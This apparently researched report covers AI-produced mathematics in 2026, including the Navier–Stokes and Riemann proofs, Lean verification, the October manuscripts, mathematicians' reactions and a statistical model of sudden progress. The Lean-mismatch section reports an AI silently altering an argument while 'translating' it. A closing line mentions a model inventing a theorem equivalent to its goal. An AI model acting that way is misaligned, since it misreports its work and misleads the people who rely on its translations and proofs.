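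Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence. The similar approach is weak evidence of copying, because the agents could read a stored version of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result, unlike the other, needs no force. However, OpenAI's own account shows that news of the pair's work influenced the timing of its effort and its choice of problems. The news also gave OpenAI a useful indication, before it spent millions of dollars, that AI might be able to solve such a problem.

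OpenAI has acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the Euler result with a smooth force and says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. On November 20 the pair announced their own solution to Navier–Stokes, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

### A Lean proof that does not match the paper

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. Lean accepts the Lean version, but the written proof could still be wrong if its argument differs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two versions do differ.

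The simplest example from Bastounis and colleagues uses the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof of this that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is actually 1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

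One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work occurs in an estimate on a repeating two-dimensional pattern. The argument splits a function F into waves and solves an equation for each one. Solving it can make the wave at frequency k about k times larger, and taking m derivatives multiplies the wave by up to another kᵐ. If the first s derivatives of F are bounded, its wave at frequency k is no larger than about 1/kˢ.

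| | Derivatives of F used | Largest contribution of a wave at frequency k |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | m + 4 | about 1/k³ |
| Lean | m + 5 | about 1/k⁴ |

The number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite. The paper's claim is stronger because it uses one fewer derivative, and the Lean estimate does not establish it. But F has derivatives of every order, so the weaker Lean estimate may be enough for the theorem.

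The other mismatch is in the argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper and the Lean version bound the same integral, but use different inequalities and reach different bounds. Unlike the paper's bound, the Lean bound depends partly on how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies from place to place.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and say it needs the same peer review as any other. They also argue that no computer program could faithfully translate every mathematical text, because some ambiguities are too hard to resolve. Specialists can still compare an individual paper with its code, though this takes a long time.

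The mismatch does not undermine the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 6

OpenAI's next release covered far more problems. Reports of its size range from 372 to 722, mainly because they count different things.

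| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave to the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts on the day of release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after withdrawals the next day |
| 372 | Families of related manuscripts |
| 377 | New results, according to some news reports |
| 706 | "Significant results", in Understanding AI's November article |

OpenAI's online repository groups the manuscripts into families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and other proofs of the same result. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* gives the figure of 377 alongside the other two. The 377 may be higher than 372 because a few families contain more than one main result. The 706 is close to the number of manuscripts, so it probably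 isn't a count of separate problems.

Some families offer significant progress on a problem rather than a solution, so the share of problems solved may be lower than 9% (372 out of 4,000).

The method was much simpler than for Navier–Stokes. One agent responding to one prompt produced nearly all the results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026). The prompt was to give a full solution even if the problem was "open", thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). An average result took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. This average covers only the successes, not the roughly 3,600 other problems.

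The release included a new upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows with n. With the method taught in schools, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The previous record cut this factor to about 5.2, and the new result cuts it to about 4.8. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, according to a summary that thezvi quotes.

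Another result was about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros relevant to primes have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region near real part 1 that narrows at greater heights. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8, at any height. This result was one of the few exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, and people edited the paper to make it easier to read.

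OpenAI found its first errors within a day. On October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Together, these 17 were about 2% of the original manuscripts. The three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

More errors are likely to be in the results that nobody has formalised. When Techno-Science reported on the release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, which is around 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the results without one could contain problems.

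OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about the release. OpenAI does not pay the group's members, who include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*). The group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each result. It did not endorse the proofs, and it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use (Exame, 2026, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*).

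### Kakeya, algorithms and a withheld proof

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results, which it called "raw research data", according to Infobae. OpenAI asked outside specialists to form independent groups to verify them.

The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets with room for a needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still be large when measured by the number of small boxes needed to cover it. If each box is a thousandth as wide as the needle is long, it takes about a thousand boxes to cover a line as long as the needle, a million to cover a filled square with sides of that length, and a billion to cover a solid cube. According to the conjecture, as the boxes shrink, the number needed to cover a Kakeya set in three dimensions must grow at essentially the same rate as for a solid cube.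 Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says its proof covers any number of dimensions.

Infobae instead describes this result as a conjecture about waves that had been open since 1991. Both descriptions would be consistent if the model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which implies the Kakeya conjecture.

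The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose someone has to make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best methods take about 1.3ⁿ. The hypothesis is that the base, here 1.3, can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. If it is false, some method takes about 1.01ⁿ steps, another takes 1.001ⁿ, and so on. With 1,000 choices, 1.3ⁿ has 114 digits, while 1.01ⁿ is about 21,000. Such methods could still be slow in practice, because these formulas leave out fixed overheads that might be enormous.

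A disproof would not settle whether P equals NP, another Millennium problem. That depends on whether the number of steps can be kept from growing faster than some fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, which is a much stronger condition.

OpenAI's third claim is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental particles, exists in the mathematical sense. Solving the Millennium problem requires constructing the theory rigorously and proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. OpenAI's claim as reported covers only existence, which would leave the mass gap unproven.

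OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has let a committee of five physicists decide what to do with it, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before they publish it. Until then, other experts can't judge the claim. OpenAI released the model's output for the other two results.

### Who did what in the Riemann proof

On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis gives a precise limit on how unevenly the primes can occur. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error is at most about 1.1 million, with a similar limit for every larger number.

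Alpöge described the work in a four-page note. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began in earnest on October 6, and the main breakthrough came on November 15, when he and Claude combined several mathematical methods. They reached a more general version of the hypothesis the next day.

Alpöge says he directed the research towards an approach he thought promising. He credits Claude with important ideas for combining existing methods into a new one. One concerned theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The proof uses a chain of them, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge also admits that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is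 the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

By this account, the Riemann proof is joint work rather than an autonomous result, because the choice of approach is a large hint. The note can't show how much Claude would have achieved without that hint.

Early reviewers say a core idea of the Riemann proof is to carry methods from the Weil conjectures over to ordinary whole numbers, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The Weil conjectures, which mathematicians finished proving in the 1970s, include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. For example, if only remainders on division by 5 count, eight pairs satisfy the equation y² = x³ + x + 1. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity", which makes nine. Under the theorem, this total can differ from 5 + 1 = 6 by at most 2√5, or about 4.5, and here the difference is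 3.

Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced it a few hours after Alpöge's proof, according to Understanding AI, and mathematicians are still working through it.

### What the Lean certification covers

Alpöge published his proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

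On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in the checking. Mint (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification.

They first confirmed that the code proves the right statement. Two comparison tools showed that the statement matches the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this version. Because the statement was in Mathlib long before the proof, nobody could have weakened it to make the proof easier.

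They then checked that every step is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result. Con-leche took Sutherland just over three minutes, and another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

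Sutherland confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that dozens of people had compiled the code without finding an error.

Sutherland's checks also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 3, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes. The proof does not cover every function to which mathematicians would like to extend the hypothesis.

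This is strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The problem Bastounis and colleagues found with Navier–Stokes doesn't arise here, because Alpöge published no ordinary written proof that the Lean code could contradict. It could arise later if someone writes one.

### The prize and the missing explanation

By December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft that explains the proof's methods, and Alpöge plans to write a proper explanation himself. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said no human yet fully understood the proof.

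The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Even if a journal published the proof in early 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," according to IBTimes Australia. He called the announcement historically significant but expected that understanding the proof would take time.

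### What the cases show about autonomy

The Riemann proof, the most famous of these results, had the clearest human direction. The October manuscripts were arguably the most autonomous, since most came from a single prompt, and Navier–Stokes falls in between. An AI system that finds hundreds of proofs without help may therefore still need an expert for the hardest problems, or the expert may only have saved time. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model working with and without an expert.

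Outsiders can't run that comparison because they have no access to the models. Later access would help only partly, because the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are now public and a future model could be trained on them or find them online.

The cases are also hard to compare because the available information about computation differs. OpenAI disclosed the number of tokens and an approximate cost for Navier–Stokes, and the average computation per success for the October results. News reports of the Riemann proof don't say how much computation Claude used or how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell from them whether it found the proof in one sustained effort or after thousands of unsuccessful ones.

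The companies benefit from impressive results and control much of the evidence. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof as information about the pace of AI progress. Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive about the Riemann proof and published it five days later, the day after the company's shares began trading. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment. According to Infobae, Tao told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions, which lets the company choose who writes the papers.

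Lean cannot check how much people helped. To do that, outsiders would need the full prompts, the agents' messages and a record of the failed attempts. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

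## Do mathematicians describe a gradual change or a break?

Several leading mathematicians commented on AI repeatedly during 2026, and they sounded far more alarmed in autumn than in spring. Only part of their alarm concerned what the systems can do. A professor may become much more worried about her students' careers or the conduct of AI companies without changing her estimate of the models' ability.

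### Terence Tao, from useful assistant to "war footing"

In March 2026 Tao told a conference in Los Angeles that AI was ready for serious use in mathematics because it now "saves more time than it wastes". Nicholson reports that Tao, who had compared o1 to a mediocre graduate student in September 2024, changed his mind because the range of tasks he could give AI had gradually widened.

Tao's March statement supports the view that AI progressed steadily past a threshold, because the bar he describes is fixed and a small improvement is enough to cross it. Suppose a right answer saves an hour and a wrong one wastes half an hour. A mathematician who asks ten questions and gets three right answers saves 180 minutes and loses 210, so she would have done better without AI. With four right answers, she saves 240 minutes and loses 180, so AI saves her an hour overall.

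Tao found the models useful as assistants but not as peers, and more helpful for scanning known methods than for deep original ideas. The same month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI made his work "richer and broader" but that he still did the core of it with pen and paper, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He said a paper without the extra plots, code and references would not take much less time than before. In April he told Quanta Magazine that AI had "really started being useful" for many tasks in 2025, dating the change to a year rather than to one model.

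In his August essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao deliberately set aside the question of how capable AI is. He asked readers to suppose, whether or not they believed it, that AI would soon manage a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and to consider what mathematics would then be for. He also warned that most public evidence about AI's ability came from uncontrolled conditions.

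Tao expected the profession to become turbulent. He compared this to the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, which began when Bertrand Russell found in 1901 that the usual assumptions about sets contradicted each other. Tao wrote that journals, hiring rules and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce, and that they may work badly once proofs are abundant. The foundational crisis lasted about 30 years, so the comparison suggests a deep change but not necessarily a quick one.

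By early September, Tao was describing damage that had already happened. He wrote about a young mathematician named Stadlmann, who had published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts that Tao was relieved she had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future of his discipline.

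At Caltech on October 9, Terence Tao called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "now actively harmful" to mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Around the same time, he told a journalist that he was on a "war footing", and Bumiller writes in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that he was doing very little mathematics. In a later lecture at Harvard, he urged colleagues to move from "Math 1.0" to "Math 2.0", in which people pose questions, explain theorems and direct AI tools, which find the technical solutions (Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, citing Business Insider).

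These remarks support the view that the consequences for mathematicians changed abruptly. Tao comes closest to dating a break in an image from one of his talks. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reproduces the image and labels it as mathematics before and after October 6, 2026, the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. But the release date is little evidence of when the ability behind the manuscripts developed, or whether it came in one step.

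### Timothy Gowers and the flood that came

In 2000, Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics and people would concentrate on the ideas. He thought it was unlikely to last, because he expected computers to become good enough at proving theorems within a century to transform pure research.

His recent reports describe AI meeting a series of standards, each higher than the last. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he wrote on Twitter that he had "crossed an interesting threshold". The model had taken about 20 seconds to prove a statement he needed, which he thought would have taken him around an hour. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro produced work that he judged worthy of a thesis chapter. Later that month, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, he wrote that AI had "solved a major open problem" that many mathematicians had tried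 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AIs are “One of Us”*, 2026).

In July he reported that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He was glad the problems were solved but found the experience "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Less than a year separates the 20-second lemma from the problems that had held Gowers up. That is fast progress, but he did not give successive models the same problems, so his experience cannot show whether the progress was speeding up or included a sudden jump.

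On August 12, Gowers (2026) proposed an informal test in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* Language models work much faster than people, so if they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, there would be "much more of a flood of results". He concluded that they were not. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released its 372 groups of results.

The flood of results removed his evidence but does not prove the opposite. A model that is very strong in some fields and weak in others can also produce hundreds of results if it is given enough problems, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000.

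Gowers's language had already changed before that release. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, he told Mint, in *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, that he did not want to say it was all over for mathematicians, but certainly did not want to say that it wasn't. Nine days later, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics was facing a crisis. He leads a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He wrote that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared now that language models can prove such theorems without insights from that work. He had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised him.

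Steady progress can still surprise people who expected it to be slower. Andrew Blumberg and Geordie Williamson reacted differently to much the same results. Blumberg, one of the organisers of First Proof, called the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do", in a comment quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Williamson, of the University of Sydney, lectured at the congress the same month. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) called recent progress "surprising and confronting" and found it hard not to see a turning point.

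### The theory-building objection

In spring 2026 many mathematicians believed that AI would take over proofs but not the work around them. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) describes a rough consensus, at a meeting held shortly before the unit distance result, that humans would still define the right concepts, understand why a proof works and decide which questions matter.

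Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, holds a version of this view that allows for much stronger AI. He expects people to develop new theories and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details. At a press conference that month, he said that as the models improve, "we'll redefine what are technical details", according to Understanding AI. Jordan Ellenberg similarly argued in a 2014 book that mathematicians have stayed ahead of computers by reclassifying work as mere computation once a machine can do it.

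Deng sees the change as gradual, and his view fits the history of calculators and computer algebra. But his view is hard to test, because if any task that AI masters becomes a technical detail, no achievement by an AI system can count against the claim that people do the rest. The view would fail only if the remaining work became too small to occupy a profession, or if AI also became better at finding the new theories.

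Jacob Tsimerman, who received his Fields Medal alongside Deng, expects that to happen. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he told Quanta Magazine AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. In his congress lecture, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he said AI would produce proofs, new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

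When Understanding AI raised the theory-building objection, Tsimerman answered that people had also said language models would never do mathematics, and later that they would solve contest problems but never do research. Those failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI cannot do. They do not show that models will learn to build theories as quickly, because developers can train a model on answers that a program can check, and no program can yet check whether a definition is fruitful.

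*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* instead argues that people who predict mathematicians will be replaced wrongly assume the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems, when mathematicians also want to find significant truths and understand how they connect. This answers a prediction about proofs alone, but Tsimerman's prediction also covers conjectures and definitions, so the argument would need a reason why people must do those themselves.

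All of Tsimerman's statements here are forecasts. If they come true, AI will have passed a very high bar, but in July he did not claim that it already had, and he did not describe a jump.

### Daniel Litt's changing list of what models lack

In an interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge dates to January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the open problems that AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem. He doubted that the models raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, because finding papers was never the main bottleneck. He also thought people were probably misreporting how much the models helped them.

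Litt stressed how uneven the models were. They were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps. In algebraic geometry, his own field, they mostly looked for a published result close to the question and reasoned one or two steps further. If he asked a model to find an interesting new example there, it would fail essentially every time. He compared a model to a single mathematician with particular strengths, and said the three or four leading models resembled each other far more than human mathematicians do.

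But he did not think mathematics was special. He thought the biggest obstacle was that models could not carry out any task that takes a person six months. Once they could do software projects of that length, he would not be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematical research too.

The Algorithmic Bridge says his olympiad comparison was obsolete by May, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. His judgement about examples in algebraic geometry held until the Jacobian counterexample in July. The published summary of a September conversation in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) lists intuition, theory building, choosing the right questions and big-picture understanding as still missing.

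Litt's list had moved since January towards abilities that are harder to measure. This fits Tsimerman's complaint about moving goalposts, but Litt had mentioned some of the same gaps in January, when he said that no one had seen models develop the analogies and philosophies that guide mathematicians. He also credited the unit distance result without hesitation. His statements, taken in order, support the view that AI met several standards in quick succession while remaining uneven.

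Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University helped to create First Proof, which tested a similar doubt. He told Scientific American that its questions were meant to require some originality, not just a mash-up of standard techniques. After the February round, he said the AI answers contained mistakes that no person who understood the words would make. Litt said the AI systems had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". By October, ProofCouncil had answered nine of ten new questions correctly. The originality needed to prove a lemma was therefore no longer a reliable barrier for AI, though a lemma with a 12-page proof is still far smaller than a theory.

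### An August verdict tested by the autumn

The fullest case for calm was *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay that the security expert Bruce Schneier republished on his blog, Schneier on Security, in August. Three months of results are enough to test parts of it.

| Claim in August | Position in late November |
|---|---|
| AI models are "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" | Hard to defend for solving stated problems, unsettled for the whole job |
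| AI's advances are either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques | Fits Navier–Stokes well, untested for many of the October proofs |
| No AI has built a substantial new theory to solve a problem | Not refuted, but experts are still digesting the largest proofs |
| AI will gain this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later" | Open |

The first claim has held up worst, because OpenAI's agents finished a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem within a month of the essay, after experienced mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades. Academic mathematicians also choose problems, supervise students and judge other people's work, and the autumn results provide little evidence about AI's ability to do these things.

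The second claim depends on a distinction that is less sharp than it looks. Gowers illustrates this with Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. If the theorem were false, then for every number N, some odd number above N would not be such a sum. Vinogradov refuted this by showing that there is an N with no such exceptions above it, so in form he found a counterexample. But nearly all his effort went into proving something about every large odd number, and nobody would call his result a lucky find.

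The claim about theories is the hardest to settle. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof extended a method that two Spanish mathematicians had already developed. Alpöge says he and Claude combined existing methods into a new one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. No human fully understands that proof yet, so it is impossible to say whether specialists will come to regard the new method as a new theory.

### What mathematicians said together

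Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, which three more have since joined. They began by writing that language models had improved dramatically over the past few months and could now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics (Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* carries the full text in Romanian). This supports both rapid improvement and a threshold crossed, though the letter gives no measurements that would distinguish the two.

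Most of the letter is about harm. The medallists called the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that solving problems is a tool for reaching understanding, which takes time and human contact. Tao and Deng both signed, Deng seven weeks after describing himself as one of the more optimistic. He could sign without changing his view of what AI can do.

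Gowers and Tsimerman did not sign the letter. Gowers objected to its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians, himself included, want understanding mainly to solve problems rather than the other way round, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He agreed with the signatories that there was a crisis.

In a second open letter, dated September 16, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made a stronger claim about ability. They told the society's president that AI models were working "at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject". They saw a significant chance of superhuman ability within a similarly short time and asked the society to treat the situation as an emergency. Times Higher Education reports that the number of signatories rose to almost 200.

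The signatories are well placed to judge the first point. They also infer that the same systems are probably about as strong in cybersecurity, weapons control and the design of biological agents. This inference is weaker, because mathematics offers unusually good conditions for training, and Astra scores higher in mathematics than in software engineering, according to Epoch.

In late October, more than 300 people attended a hastily arranged Royal Society meeting in London, and 700 joined online. Jon Keating, one of its organisers, told the Guardian that mathematicians had felt almost besieged, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. In the same article, Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, describes waking up each day wondering what has been solved. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept when OpenAI published its October manuscripts because many problems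 he had been working on were solved at once. He compared it to losing a house, and said one can build another just as beautiful.

Duminil-Copin's account is direct evidence that one researcher's working life changed suddenly. But the speakers in London were mainly concerned with who controls the systems. Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute feared that companies would keep knowledge behind paywalls. He pointed out that at CERN, the European physics laboratory, a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the main accelerator. The meeting produced no joint statement, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

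### Whose opinions reach the public

The best-known opinions do not come from a random sample of mathematicians. *From Solvers to Research* collects mathematicians' public reflections but warns that its selection does not estimate what the community thinks. Understanding AI's reporter was surprised to find many mathematicians at the July congress optimistic about the near future of their own work. Letters of alarm are signed by people who are alarmed, and the published totals do not show how many others read the letters and declined to sign.

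AI companies also affect who speaks and about what. Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* points out that OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result in May included comments by nine prominent mathematicians, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gowers, Litt and Tsimerman were among the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper. In August OpenAI invited about 40 mathematicians to its offices for a discussion that assumed AI will become superhuman at mathematics. Their comments there about the future would be weak evidence of whether they accepted that assumption.

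Gowers has contacts at OpenAI, usually gets its new models a few days early and has free access to its most capable public ones, but says the company has never paid him. Tsimerman took leave from his university to join OpenAI's safety team. His job could incline him to believe in rapid progress, but he may equally have taken it because he already believed in it. He says he wants to direct people towards safety research.

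Some people who work for AI laboratories avoid the boldest claims. At the Stanford meeting, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that news that AI had conquered mathematics was "not quite precise". In June, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that the models' weakness was that they did not understand why they were doing what they were doing and had no broader agenda. Nestor Guillen of New York University nevertheless suspects that the companies encourage talk of replacement to raise their valuations.

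Unequal access to models may bias the record more than pay does. The model behind the October manuscripts was unreleased, so most mathematicians could judge it only by the successes OpenAI published. OpenAI's staff could also see its failures and compare it with earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that institutions in Romania, where she was born, and in most other countries cannot apply.

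## Can steady improvement produce a sudden run of solved problems?

On a single day in October 2026, an AI model solved many of the problems Hugo Duminil-Copin was working on. That could have happened even if the model had improved no faster than its predecessors. Several ordinary effects can turn steady improvement into a sudden run of results, and simple calculations give a rough idea of their size.

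### Why scores rise fastest in the middle

Suppose a measures a system's ability and b measures a problem's difficulty on the same scale. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success as

P = 1/(1 + exp(b − a)).

When an AI's ability equals a problem's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the problem. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. The table shows the expected score on a test of equally hard problems.

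| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each column to the next, but the score rises by 3 points at either end and by 23 in the middle. Going from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units of ability. That takes about five years if ability rises by a tenth of a unit a month, and one year if it rises by half a unit a month. The curve therefore looks sudden only if ability is rising fairly fast or people test rarely.

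Solving the formula for ability minus difficulty gives ln(P/(1 − P)), the logit of the score P. Here are three often-quoted scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, with the launch score rounded to 5%.

| Date | Score | Logit | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | −2.9 | – |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 0.9 |

On these figures, progress became about three times as fast after May, but part of the apparent rise comes from a correction Epoch made to the test in June. The correction raised scores across the board but barely changed the rankings, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The system that scored 48% in May got 75.6% on the corrected problems, a logit of 1.1, so the correction accounts for about a third of the apparent rise since May.

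The three scores also come from very different systems: a small OpenAI model, a Google agent with no token limit, and OpenAI's flagship. A fairer series compares OpenAI's models on the corrected problems.

| Model | Date | Score | Logit | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 19.5% | −1.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 72.5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 0.5 |

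Most of the acceleration has gone. The rest depends on a single problem, because Astra missed one of 41. If it had missed two, its logit would be 3.0 and the rise would be 0.4 a month, the same as before. If it had missed none, the logit would be infinite. By contrast, in an OpenAI table reproduced by Vellum, a software company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, the same as Fable 5 scored in June.

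The formula also treats all the problems as equally hard. If their difficulty varies, the average score climbs more slowly than the curve, so logits understate how much ability has risen.

### How small gains in reliability make long proofs possible

A proof fails if any essential step is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L steps right with probability pᴸ. A 100-step proof therefore succeeds 37% of the time when p is 99%, and 90% of the time when p is 99.9%.

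Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Wrong steps per 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step proof succeeds | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 100-step proof succeeds | 2% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 1,000-step proof succeeds | 0% | 0% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% |

The models would improve modestly on short lemmas, but on 1,000-step theorems the first four would prove almost none, the fifth 8%, and the sixth 29%.

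The steps in a real proof are not independent. A bad idea at the start can ruin everything after it, and one hard step may account for most of the risk of failure. In First Proof's second batch, GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, and more reliable algebra would not have fixed that error.

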